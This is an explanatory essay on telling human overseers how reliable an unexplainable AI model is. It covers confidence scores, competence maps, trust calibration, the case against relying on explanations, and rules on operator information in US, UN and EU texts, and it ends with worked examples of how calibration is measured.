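# Communicating model uncertainty and competence limits to human overseers

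## What an overseer needs to know about a model that cannot be explained

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person, the overseer, decides whether to accept, check or override what the system does. Often the overseer cannot learn why the system produced a given output, because nobody knows. A neural network computes its outputs using millions or billions of numerical weights, which are set by training rather than written by engineers as rules. Engineers usually cannot translate the computation behind a particular output into reasons that another person could evaluate. Some researchers and officials therefore propose telling overseers how likely an output is to be right and where the system works well or badly. Similarly, a doctor may know little about the chemistry of a blood test and still use it sensibly, because she knows how often it misses the disease.

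The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main AI platform for targeting. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that computer-vision models find potential targets in live satellite or drone video and mark them with a yellow box. Human analysts are responsible for validating the labels. CSIS holds that the platform speeds up targeting without loss of rigour. The journalist Katrina Manson is less sure. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), she describes an army targeter, sceptical at first, who ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little visibility into why the machine had flagged each target. Neither account gives the rate at which analysts let wrong labels through, so we cannot tell whether the targeter was careless. His clicking may have been reasonable if such labels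 were right 999 times in 1,000, but it was dangerous if they were right only three times in four. Knowing how often the labels were right would have helped him even if nobody could explain why the machine had flagged a target.

### One aid, 1,000 images

Suppose an aid of this kind labels 1,000 images of vehicles by type, and an analyst decides what to do with each label. Haze obscures 200 of the images. Someone later establishes what every vehicle really was, which yields this (invented) record:

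| Images | Number | Label right | Label wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| Hazy | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 880 | 120 | 88% |

The analyst could receive this information as a reliability figure, which is how often the system was right over many cases (here, 88%). She could also receive a competence map, which describes the conditions under which the system performs well or badly (95% in clear air, 60% in haze). Or the aid could show a confidence score, an estimate of the probability that each label is correct, so that "truck" appears on her screen with 60% beside it.

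The aid is 88% accurate overall, but an analyst who relies on that figure will doubt its labels slightly too much on clear images and far too little on hazy ones. Two thirds of its errors are in a fifth of the images, and she can't tell from the overall figure which images those are.

All of these numbers depend on what counts as correct. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the three men inside died. The survivor says they were farm labourers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected. Either way, the software was right that there was a vehicle, but even a 99% score at detecting vehicles would not have helped the commander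 judge whether the men inside were legitimate targets.

The usefulness of a confidence score depends on its calibration and its discrimination, and a score can have either without the other. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its observed accuracy, so about 80% of the outputs given 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is the score's ability to rank correct outputs above wrong ones. If the aid attached 88% to every image, the score would be perfectly calibrated over the whole set, since 88% of the labels are correct, but it would have no discrimination. With time to check only 200 images, the analyst would have to pick them at random and could expect to find about 24 errors. If the aid instead attached 95% to clear images and 60% to hazy ones, she would check the hazy ones and see all 80 of their errors.

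The general result behind this is a 1951 theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, cited in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026). If two sets of judgments are both well calibrated and one spreads more widely around the same average, the wider set is at least as good for any decision maker, whatever the stakes. Scores of 95% and 60% spread around an average of 88% in this way.

Now let the aid attach 99% to clear images and 90% to hazy ones. The ranking has not changed, so the analyst with time for 200 checks still picks the right 200. But an analyst whose instructions are to check anything below 85% will check nothing. Discrimination is enough for deciding where to look first. To decide whether an output is good enough to act on, she needs calibration too. (How engineers produce such scores and measure both properties is a technical matter of its own.)

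### Trust, and why more of it is not the aim

How the analyst responds to the aid is separate from these properties. The standard account of that response comes from research on autopilots and industrial controllers that long predates current AI. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in the journal *Human Factors*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. Reliance is a behaviour, and here means acting on an output without checking it. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, or may doubt it but use it anyway because there is too much else to do.

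Lee and See argue that trust matters most when a system is too complex for its user to understand fully, as an unexplained model is for its overseer. They distinguish three kinds of information on which a person can base trust: performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). For a model that nobody can explain, information about process is largely missing. Confidence scores, reliability figures and competence maps all supply information about performance, but this may not be enough, because Lee and See warn that trust with a single basis can be volatile.

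Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches the system's performance. It is a property of the person, so a well-calibrated model can still have a badly calibrated user. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. In one of their examples of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In an example of distrust, paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

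They also ask that trust be specific, so that it follows the capabilities of particular functions and changes with the situation. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for trust calibration, treats miscalibration as the signed gap between a person's trust and the machine's estimated trustworthiness. In the vehicle example, an analyst who trusts every label at 88% has a gap of zero for the aid as a whole, but she overtrusts it by 28 points in haze and undertrusts it by 7 in clear air. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) asks whether trust tracks capability under the conditions users meet, which an overall rating cannot show.

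Calibrating trust is different from raising it. Lee and See's first recommendation to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust". One reason is that trust responds to things unrelated to performance. They cite research in which a formal photograph of the author made an article seem more trustworthy, and a study of target detection in which more realistic images increased both trust in the automated cues and reliance on them. A more attractive display might likewise raise the analyst's trust in every label. That would help a little with the clear images, where she doubts too much, and hurt with the hazy ones, where the aid would still be wrong four times in ten. Calibrating her trust would mean lowering it for the hazy labels. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) also argues against efforts that push trust in only one direction. Lee and See also recommend showing how past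 performance depends on the situation, as a competence map does.

### Two ways to rely wrongly

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. If the analyst accepts all 1,000 labels, she over-relies 120 times; if she rejects them all, she under-relies 880 times. Under-reliance attracts less attention, but it happens. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a fighter pilot turned off an AI assistant before it could support the flight. Whether that was under-reliance depends on how good the assistant's help would have been, which cannot be known from this episode.

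Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes users deferring to the system even when contradictory evidence is available. Automation bias is a habit, whereas over-reliance is an error in a particular case. The habit would seldom lead the analyst into error on the clear images. Superficial checking does not cure it. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) lists checking that confirms only plausibility as a failure of reliance. A blurred shape labelled "truck" will usually pass such a check because it looks plausible as a truck.

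How often people agree with a machine doesn't show whether they rely on it appropriately. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that an observer cannot infer reliance when a person's first judgment already matches the machine's advice. The informative cases are disagreements, where the person either keeps their judgment or switches, rightly or wrongly. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on lawyers' use of AI tools, recommends measuring both how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. An analyst who accepts all 1,000 outputs would score 100% on the first measure and zero on the second.

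*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are distinct ideas, but that experimenters measure them in largely the same way. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that used objective measures of appropriate reliance, and argue that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so their results may not apply to trained analysts.

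### What has to go right

The map or scores will improve the analyst's decisions only if the estimates are right, they reach her in a form she can use, she acts on them, and she can do better than the aid where it is weak.

The estimate can be badly wrong. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, from the news site Defense One, recounts a test described by Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force. An experimental target-recognition program did well in perfect conditions but failed after a subtle change. The program's own estimate of its success rate was 90%, but the true rate was nearer 25%. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* adds that engineers had trained the program to find a single missile from an oblique angle and then asked it to find several from almost overhead. Both articles are press accounts of one general's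 remarks, so the details deserve some caution, but the mechanism is the familiar one of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which developers build and test a model and those it meets in use. The vehicle aid could face milder versions. If half the images were hazy instead of a fifth, its overall accuracy would drop to 77.5% with no change in the aid itself. A dust storm might also be a kind of haze that the tests behind the 60% figure did not include.

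A correct estimate can still be presented in a form the overseer can't use. A map of a model's competence helps only a person who can tell which part of it applies to the current situation. An operator can see haze, for example, but may not notice a slightly misaligned sensor. Lee and See therefore recommend that designers help operators classify the situation they face, and note that the amount of supporting information has to fit the time available for the decision. That time can be very short. According to Manson's figures, as reported by GZERO Media, Maven went from around 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once large language models were added to the system.

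A confidence score of 60% is no use to an analyst who has no time to treat it differently from one of 95%. Lee and See report that people who had other tasks besides monitoring a highly reliable automated system tended to miss its failures, while people whose only task was monitoring caught almost all of them. Experienced pilots showed the same pattern. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also argues that even a perfectly rational decision maker struggles to benefit from a model's extra information when she is unsure how good its predictions are. If the analyst is right on 65% of hazy images, and knows only that the model's accuracy there lies somewhere between 40% and 80%, she cannot tell whether to rely on her own judgment or the model's.

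The remaining condition is that she can do better than the aid where it is weak. This is easy to forget because it concerns the person and not the information. If the analyst accepts every clear label, judges every hazy image herself, and is right on 75% of the hazy ones, the pair gets 760 plus 150 correct, or 91%, which beats the aid's 88%. This is called complementarity, where a human and an AI together perform better than either does alone. An analyst who is right on 75% of all images, clear or hazy, is much worse than the aid overall and still raises the total. But if she is right on only half of the hazy ones, the pair gets 860 correct, or 86%, which is worse than if she had accepted every label, even though the map was accurate and she understood it and acted on it.

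Whether a person can do better than the model in its weak spots depends largely on whether they have something the model lacks. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes a long line of studies, going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in the 1950s, in which human judgment tended on average to do worse than statistical prediction on cases like those used to build the statistical model. The paper calls this unsurprising where the human has no additional information. An analyst looking at the same hazy image as the model may therefore have little to add, while one who can order a second image or consult a radio intercept may have a good deal. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official named Cropsey says that if the service keeps its uses of AI narrow, operators retain a fairly good intuition of what the results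 should look like and can check the system's work against it. On a broader task, operators may lack that intuition, and one who learns that an output has a 60% chance of being right may have no better answer to replace it with.

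## Reliability information in place of explanation: the argument and the rules

A doctor who consults a specialist can ask whether he considered the patient's kidney disease and expect an answer. In the 1980s the computer scientist William Swartout held medical advice programs to the same standard. He thought a consultant, human or not, should be able to justify its recommendations. Today's most accurate models cannot do this. Anyone who wants to give overseers reliability information instead of explanations has to argue that reasons matter less than they seem to, and the most developed version of that argument comes from medicine.

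### The argument from medicine

The argument starts with structural engineering, where it makes sense to demand reasons. An engineer knows how steel and soil behave, can calculate how a bridge will respond to a load, and can defend each choice with those calculations. Her explanation is good evidence that the bridge will stand, because the theory behind it is close to complete. Medicine has few theories like that. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and nobody is sure why it helps. In both cases, doctors have relied on the record of results.

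Plausible explanations have also led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. High-dose chemotherapy with a bone marrow transplant had a plausible theory behind it too, and it also failed in clinical trials. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because participants who took them developed more cancer and died more often.

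Holders of this view conclude that where people understand causes poorly, a tested record deserves more trust than an explanation. By that standard, a neural network is similar to much of what doctors already rely on. It finds associations between images and diagnoses without any theory of disease. An experienced clinician also relies on associations when treating a patient who is older and sicker than anyone in the trials. Nobody can inspect the workings of her brain either, but engineers can run the network on thousands of past cases and count its mistakes. Some call a blanket preference for simple models a "lethal prejudice". If regulators insisted on models that people could follow, and those models were less accurate, patients would suffer more missed diagnoses.

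Supporters of the proposal want more than a figure such as "88%" displayed without evidence. They want regulators to treat a model roughly as they treat a drug. Regulators would approve it for named uses, discourage other uses, and test it on varied data to find where its accuracy breaks down. Trials would compare it with existing care and measure patient outcomes, and audits would continue after that.

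The drug comparison also fits some uses of AI better than others. A hospital usually finds out whether the tumour was there, but an analyst may never learn what was in the vehicle. A drug's chemistry also stays the same in a new hospital, whereas an adversary who works out which features a targeting model relies on can change how his trucks look. The case for relying on a tested record is therefore weaker in war than in radiology, though explanations are no easier to get in war.

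The other half of the argument is that current explanations are poor. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods for explaining decisions about individual patients are unlikely to win health workers' trust, make those decisions transparent or reduce bias.

Some models, such as a short checklist of weighted factors, are simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. A neural network isn't, so engineers typically apply a second procedure afterward, such as highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Suppose the vehicle aid labels a hazy shape "truck" and the highlighting falls on the shape. It would probably fall there even if the vehicle were a bus. The analyst learns which part of the image influenced the label, but that doesn't help her much in deciding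 whether the label is right. Such explanations can also be fragile, because a small change in a seemingly unrelated part of the data can shift the weight the model gives to each feature.

Babic and colleagues argue that after-the-fact explanations produce "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. The black box still makes the decision, and the explanation gives users a false impression that they understand it better. If they are right, an explanation could be worse than none, because it might raise users' trust without telling them anything about performance.

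*Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt et al., 2021) proposes that developers estimate and communicate uncertainty as a complement to explanations, because an explanation may leave people unable to tell whether a model is wrong or lacks the knowledge for the task. DARPA has funded similar research on systems that assess their own competence. Replacing explanations with uncertainty information is a stronger proposal, and it is attractive only if overseers lose little without the explanations.

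### How much explanations add

The best evidence on that comes from Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI). People in these experiments made classification decisions that were either right or wrong. Some had no help, some saw an AI's prediction, and some saw a prediction with an explanation.

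Haag measured the differences in standard deviations, which makes results from different tasks comparable. Across about 4,600 participants, people who had predictions with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the supported group would beat about 70% of the unsupported group. Most of this benefit came from the predictions, since adding an explanation to a prediction improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations across 7,706 participants (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). On the same assumption, the average person with an explanation would beat about 54% of those who saw a prediction alone, where 50% would mean no difference.

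The true gain may be smaller than 0.09. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or the exclusion of many participants from the analysis. In the comparison with predictions alone, the gain was 0.28 in studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those at low risk, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Leaving out the high-risk studies reduced the overall gain to 0.07, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

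The kind of explanation made no detectable difference, as the gaps between the estimates are within what chance would produce. The estimate was 0.11 for explanations that showed which features mattered, 0.07 for those that showed similar past cases, and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the input that would have changed the output.

The near-zero average mostly does not seem to hide large gains in some settings and large losses in others. When Haag removed five outlying results, the share of variation that chance could not account for fell from 50% to 15%, while the average barely moved. There are exceptions. Haag cites a medical image task in which explanations of why the model gave its answer went with less mental effort and better performance. In an investment task, explanations changed how people weighed the information in front of them and sometimes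 left them worse off.

This evidence only partly supports the substitution argument. It suggests that removing explanations reduces accuracy only slightly in short classification tasks. The meta-analysis can't show whether replacing them with confidence scores would help, because Haag's "prediction alone" condition combines studies that showed a bare prediction with studies that added a confidence score. A direct test would give some people confidence scores and others explanations. Haag also measured only accuracy, not decision time, trust calibration or what people learn over months of use. Most of the explanations were after-the-fact, so the results provide little evidence about models simple enough to follow directly.

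### Objections and replies

People want a reason to be accurate, but they also want to be able to argue with it. If a colleague tells the analyst that a vehicle is a truck because it has a long flat bed, she can point out that the bed is a shadow. "Truck, 60%" gives her nothing to dispute. Being able to dispute a reason matters even more to the person the decision affects. If a bank refuses a man a loan because a model puts his chance of default at 30%, and the model counted a debt he has already repaid, he can't correct the mistake unless somebody tells him the debt was counted.

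Defenders of substitution can reply that current explanations don't meet this need either, since a highlighted patch of an image contains no claim that anyone could refute. They can also say that the tests behind a score are open to challenge. The analyst can ask how many hazy images the developers used, and whether any of them showed dust instead of water vapour. This is a good reply for overseers, who need to know when to rely on the system, because questions about the tests bear directly on that. It doesn't help the loan applicant, who wants to know about his own case, so an argument about overseers shouldn't settle what the applicant gets.

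Another objection is that a model can reach the right answer for a bad reason, and a probability will not show this. In a well-known example from 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues reported on models that predict the risk of death from pneumonia. A neural network was more accurate than the alternatives, but it ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was because hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where the extra care kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who could safely go home would have sent home some of the people who most needed treatment. A confidence score would not have exposed the problem, because asthmatics did die less often and a well-calibrated model should have been confident about it.

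The reply is that the network's predictions were correct for a different question, namely who would die given the care that hospitals normally provide. A hospital could use those predictions to find patients for whom normal care isn't enough. It would be a mistake to use them for a decision that nobody had tested the network on, so supporters of the argument want approval for named uses only.

That is fair, but somebody still has to notice that the question is different. Testing the network on more records from similar hospitals would only have confirmed its accuracy, because the asthmatics in those records would also have had the extra care. Finding the problem took people who could see how the model treated asthma and knew enough medicine to find it odd. Caruana's team preferred less accurate models in which they could see and correct the weight on asthma.

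The vehicle aid could have the same weakness. If nearly all the trucks in its training images were on roads, it might have learned to treat a road as evidence of a truck. It would then be right 95% of the time on clear images, and correctly report 95% confidence, as long as the trucks stayed on roads. If a convoy drove across a field, its accuracy would fall below the confidence it reported. In the Air Force test described earlier, a change of camera angle was enough to cause this kind of failure.

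One way to meet this objection is to give explanations to developers and auditors instead of the overseer. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems and catch their flaws and biases. Developers and auditors would check for outputs that rest on bad grounds before and during deployment, and the overseer would get reliability information. This division of labour seems sensible, but adopting it means accepting that the overseer can do without reasons only if somebody else has examined them.

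Others think even this gives up too much. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) revisit doubts about the reliability of explanation methods and still defend the methods. Some philosophers also argue that a less accurate model that doctors can interpret may sometimes be better for patients than a more accurate black box, so the lethal prejudice could instead be a standing preference for accuracy. Haag's small averages are some evidence against this, but they don't settle it because most of the studies behind them used after-the-fact explanations.

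The most important practical objection is about blame. If an operator is told that an output has a 60% chance of being right and accepts it, she has knowingly taken the risk that it is wrong. But if she had three seconds and no second image, the number gave her no more control, and its main effect is on who is held responsible for the mistake. A high score causes the same problem. An analyst with 800 clear images, whose labels each have a 95% chance of being right, knows that about 40 labels are wrong but not which ones. She can accept them all and take responsibility for about 40 errors she was warned about, or check them all and lose the benefit of the aid.

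The reply is that information is only one condition of control, and her organisation has to supply the others: time, a second source of evidence, and the authority to refuse. Medicine has a similar arrangement. Nobody blames a doctor for the unknown chemistry of an approved drug prescribed for its approved use, because the manufacturer and the regulator are responsible for that. So the objection applies fully where an organisation adopts the number without the other conditions, which is tempting because displaying a percentage costs very little and extra analysts cost a lot. Whether organisations have to supply those conditions depends on the rules.

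### What operators must be told

Three texts are the obvious places to look for rules. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, covers autonomy in weapon systems. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), dated 18 December 2025, is a draft of possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons by a UN Group of Governmental Experts. Articles 13 to 15 of the EU's AI Act cover transparency, human oversight and accuracy.

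| Text | Reasons for an output | Performance figures for the operator | Limits | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | No | No, though testing is compulsory | Yes, through training | Yes |
| UN draft, December 2025 | No | No, though states should test | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13–15 | Only "where applicable" | Yes, in the instructions for use | Yes | Covered by Article 26 |

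None of them requires a confidence score for each output.

The US directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The military services must train operators and commanders to understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of a system's autonomy in realistic conditions, including what an adversary might do to it.

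The department must also test these weapons realistically, so performance figures should exist. But the directive does not require anyone to show them to the operator, who learns of them only through what her trainers decide to teach. The directive comes closest to requiring explanation when it applies the department's ethical principles for AI to these weapons. The principle of traceability calls for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how engineers developed it. That is knowledge about the system as a whole, which doesn't explain why the weapon chose one target over another.

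The UN draft covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Under it, states should use realistic testing, guidance and training to make sure that operators and people in the chain of command understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations, and its expected effects in different circumstances. States should also provide "understandable human-machine interfaces" and take measures against automation bias.

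Unlike the analyst with her labels, the operator of such a weapon makes her decision before the attack. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that the person who activates the weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. She needs an overall reliability figure or, better, a competence map for the place and conditions she is sending the weapon into. A confidence score for each target is no use to her, since the weapon can strike without her reading it.

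The draft also bears on the objection about blame. It lists interfaces, guidance and training as ways "to promote human responsibility and accountability", and says that responsibility cannot pass to machines. It makes states responsible for informing operators, which is a safeguard, but has no clause on whether an operator bears less responsibility when her state failed to inform her.

The whole draft was still open to change, and states disputed its language on reliability, among other points. At a consultation in January 2026, participants noted that wording on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. At a later session, one delegation welcomed the introduction of "predictability, explainability and traceability", according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

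On 3 September the chair presented a revised draft. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records him explaining that he had amended one paragraph because "an understanding is difficult to ensure". The new wording would ensure only that something "can be understood". The paragraph appears to be the one on capabilities and limitations. If so, the change is significant, because states would have to make the information available and intelligible but would not have to ensure that the operator understood it. The same day, the Armenian delegate welcomed the fact that the draft still had safeguards on reliability.

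The group adopted its final report by consensus that weekend. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, so its judgment of what counts as weakening is partisan, but its list of deleted terms is factual. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that Washington wanted flexibility in the text, including on human judgment. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that it understood the references to control and judgment to set no new legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law.

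Even that text is not binding. In October 2026, 163 states voted at the UN General Assembly for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026), five voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the experts work, met in Geneva the following month and ended on 21 November without opening treaty negotiations. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts have two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross called this a missed opportunity and again urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. It is therefore still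 undecided whether states will have to tell operators anything about reliability. The experts have already dropped wording on this once, so anyone who wants it in the instrument will have to argue for putting it back.

The EU's AI Act is much more specific. For systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, Article 13 requires providers to make their operation "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Providers develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers use it. The instructions must state the accuracy deployers can expect and "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. Where appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for the specific groups of people it is meant for. Article 15 repeats that the instructions must declare accuracy levels and the metrics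 behind them.

If these articles covered the vehicle aid, its developer would have to tell the analyst's employer about the 88% reliability figure and the haze. Of the three texts, the Act therefore comes closest to what proponents of the substitution argument want, because it requires a reliability figure and at least the outline of a competence map.

Article 13 has a weaker requirement for explanations. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide "information that is relevant to explain its output" only where applicable, so a provider whose system has no such ability has little to describe. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that overseers can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to give oversight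 to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The authority requirement is useful because a number alone does not give an operator authority.

Article 86 gives people such as the loan applicant a right to an explanation from the deployer when certain high-risk systems play a part in decisions that significantly affect them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Broadly, then, the Act gives performance information to the overseer and a form of explanation to the person affected, whose need for reasons was also the point of the objection about contesting a decision.

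These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, and *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the Omnibus had entered into force. The AI Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

An analyst who checks yellow boxes on the Maven platform therefore seems to fall outside all three texts. The EU's Act excludes her work, the UN draft covers only weapons that engage targets without human intervention, and the US directive covers weapon systems, whereas Maven's vision models only label images. The law of armed conflict and the Pentagon's general AI principles still apply to her work, but her own service and whoever trains her decide how much she learns about how often the boxes are right.

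## How a confidence score is made and checked

A classifier such as the vehicle aid already computes a percentage for every label, which a developer can display as a confidence score. These percentages are often too high, so engineers correct them using cases with known answers and then measure how good the corrected scores are. Both steps assume that the known cases resemble the ones the overseer will meet, and the most serious failures happen when they don't.

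### From raw output to a percentage

A classifier's computation ends with one raw number, called a logit, for each label it can give. Suppose the aid chooses among three labels, and an image yields 4 for truck, 2 for bus and 1 for car. A formula called softmax turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

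$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for label $k$ and $p_k$ is the resulting share. Truck gets 84%, bus 11% and car 4%. The aid outputs "truck" with an uncorrected confidence of 84%.

The softmax formula doesn't ensure that labels given 84% are right 84% of the time, because it turns any logits into shares that add up to 1. Training pushes the shares towards real probabilities by penalising the network for giving the true label a low share, but it does this only on the training images. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a small network of an older design, whose average confidence was close to its accuracy, with a newer 110-layer network, whose confidence was much too high.

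Guo and colleagues' explanation, which they did not claim to have proved, is that a large network eventually labels nearly every training image correctly, and from then on training can reduce the penalty only by pushing the probabilities of those labels closer to 100%. The network then gives similarly high probabilities to its labels for new images, on which it makes more mistakes. In one of their runs, a late stage of training cut the error rate on new images from 29% to 27% but made the probabilities worse. Engineers who pick the most accurate network may therefore get worse confidence scores.

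### Correcting the percentage

The remedy they recommended, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same number, the temperature $T$, before applying softmax. Engineers choose the $T$ that minimizes the penalty on labelled images that the network did not train on. With $T = 2$, the logits 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence in "truck" falls from 84% to 63%. Dividing all the logits by the same number does not change which is largest, so the label is still "truck" and the network's accuracy stays the same. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5 percentage points to 1.3.

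*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of methods for correcting confidence scores in nearly 2,000 experiments on images and tables of data. For problems with more than two labels, it describes temperature scaling as arguably still the most widely used method, but structured matrix scaling performed best. This related method has many more adjustable numbers, along with safeguards against fitting them too closely to a small sample. On image problems with more than two labels, it beat about 95% of its competitors in the average experiment, while the uncorrected scores beat fewer than 20%.

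Correction did not always help this much. When older kinds of models made yes-or-no predictions from tables of data, the best correction methods beat about 60% of their competitors, while the uncorrected scores beat about 50%. Some corrections made the scores worse. An organisation buying a system therefore needs to see the measurements, because it learns little from being told that the confidence scores "are calibrated".

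### Measuring calibration

Engineers usually show calibration with a reliability diagram. They take labelled cases that were not used for training or for choosing the correction, and sort the outputs into bins by confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%. They then plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie along the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Guo and colleagues note that the diagram does not show how many outputs each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may be based on only a few cases.

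Expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by how many outputs each bin holds:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

There are $n$ outputs in $M$ bins. Bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of them, with accuracy $\text{acc}_m$ and average confidence $\text{conf}_m$.

Suppose a model gives 100 outputs, 50 with a confidence of 0.9 and 50 with a confidence of 0.6. It gets 40 of the first 50 right and 30 of the second 50. Accuracy in the 0.9 bin is 0.8, a gap of 0.1. Accuracy in the 0.6 bin is 0.6, so there is no gap. Each bin holds half the outputs, so the calibration error is half of 0.1 plus half of 0, which is 0.05.

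The calibration error depends on the choice of bins. Suppose instead that 35 of the 50 outputs at 0.6 were right. The model would then be underconfident by 0.1 in that bin and overconfident by 0.1 in the other, for a calibration error of 0.10. If the engineers used a single bin from 0.5 to 1, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.75, and the error would be zero.

Chance also affects the measured error, because 50 outputs are a small sample. Getting 40 of them right is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 67% to 89%. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so gaps that arise by chance add up instead of cancelling, and even a perfectly calibrated model will usually show some error. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) cites evidence that the version with fixed bins can be substantially biased. The paper includes the Brier score among its main measures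 and uses calibration error only as a secondary check, with the same number of outputs in each bin.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and what happened, where $y_i$ is 1 if output $i$ was right and 0 if it was wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Some papers use a version that sums over every label the model could have given. A lower score is better. In the example, each right answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, so the upper group contributes 0.4 + 8.1 = 8.5. The lower group contributes 30 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36 = 12. The total is 20.5, and dividing by 100 gives a Brier score of 0.205.

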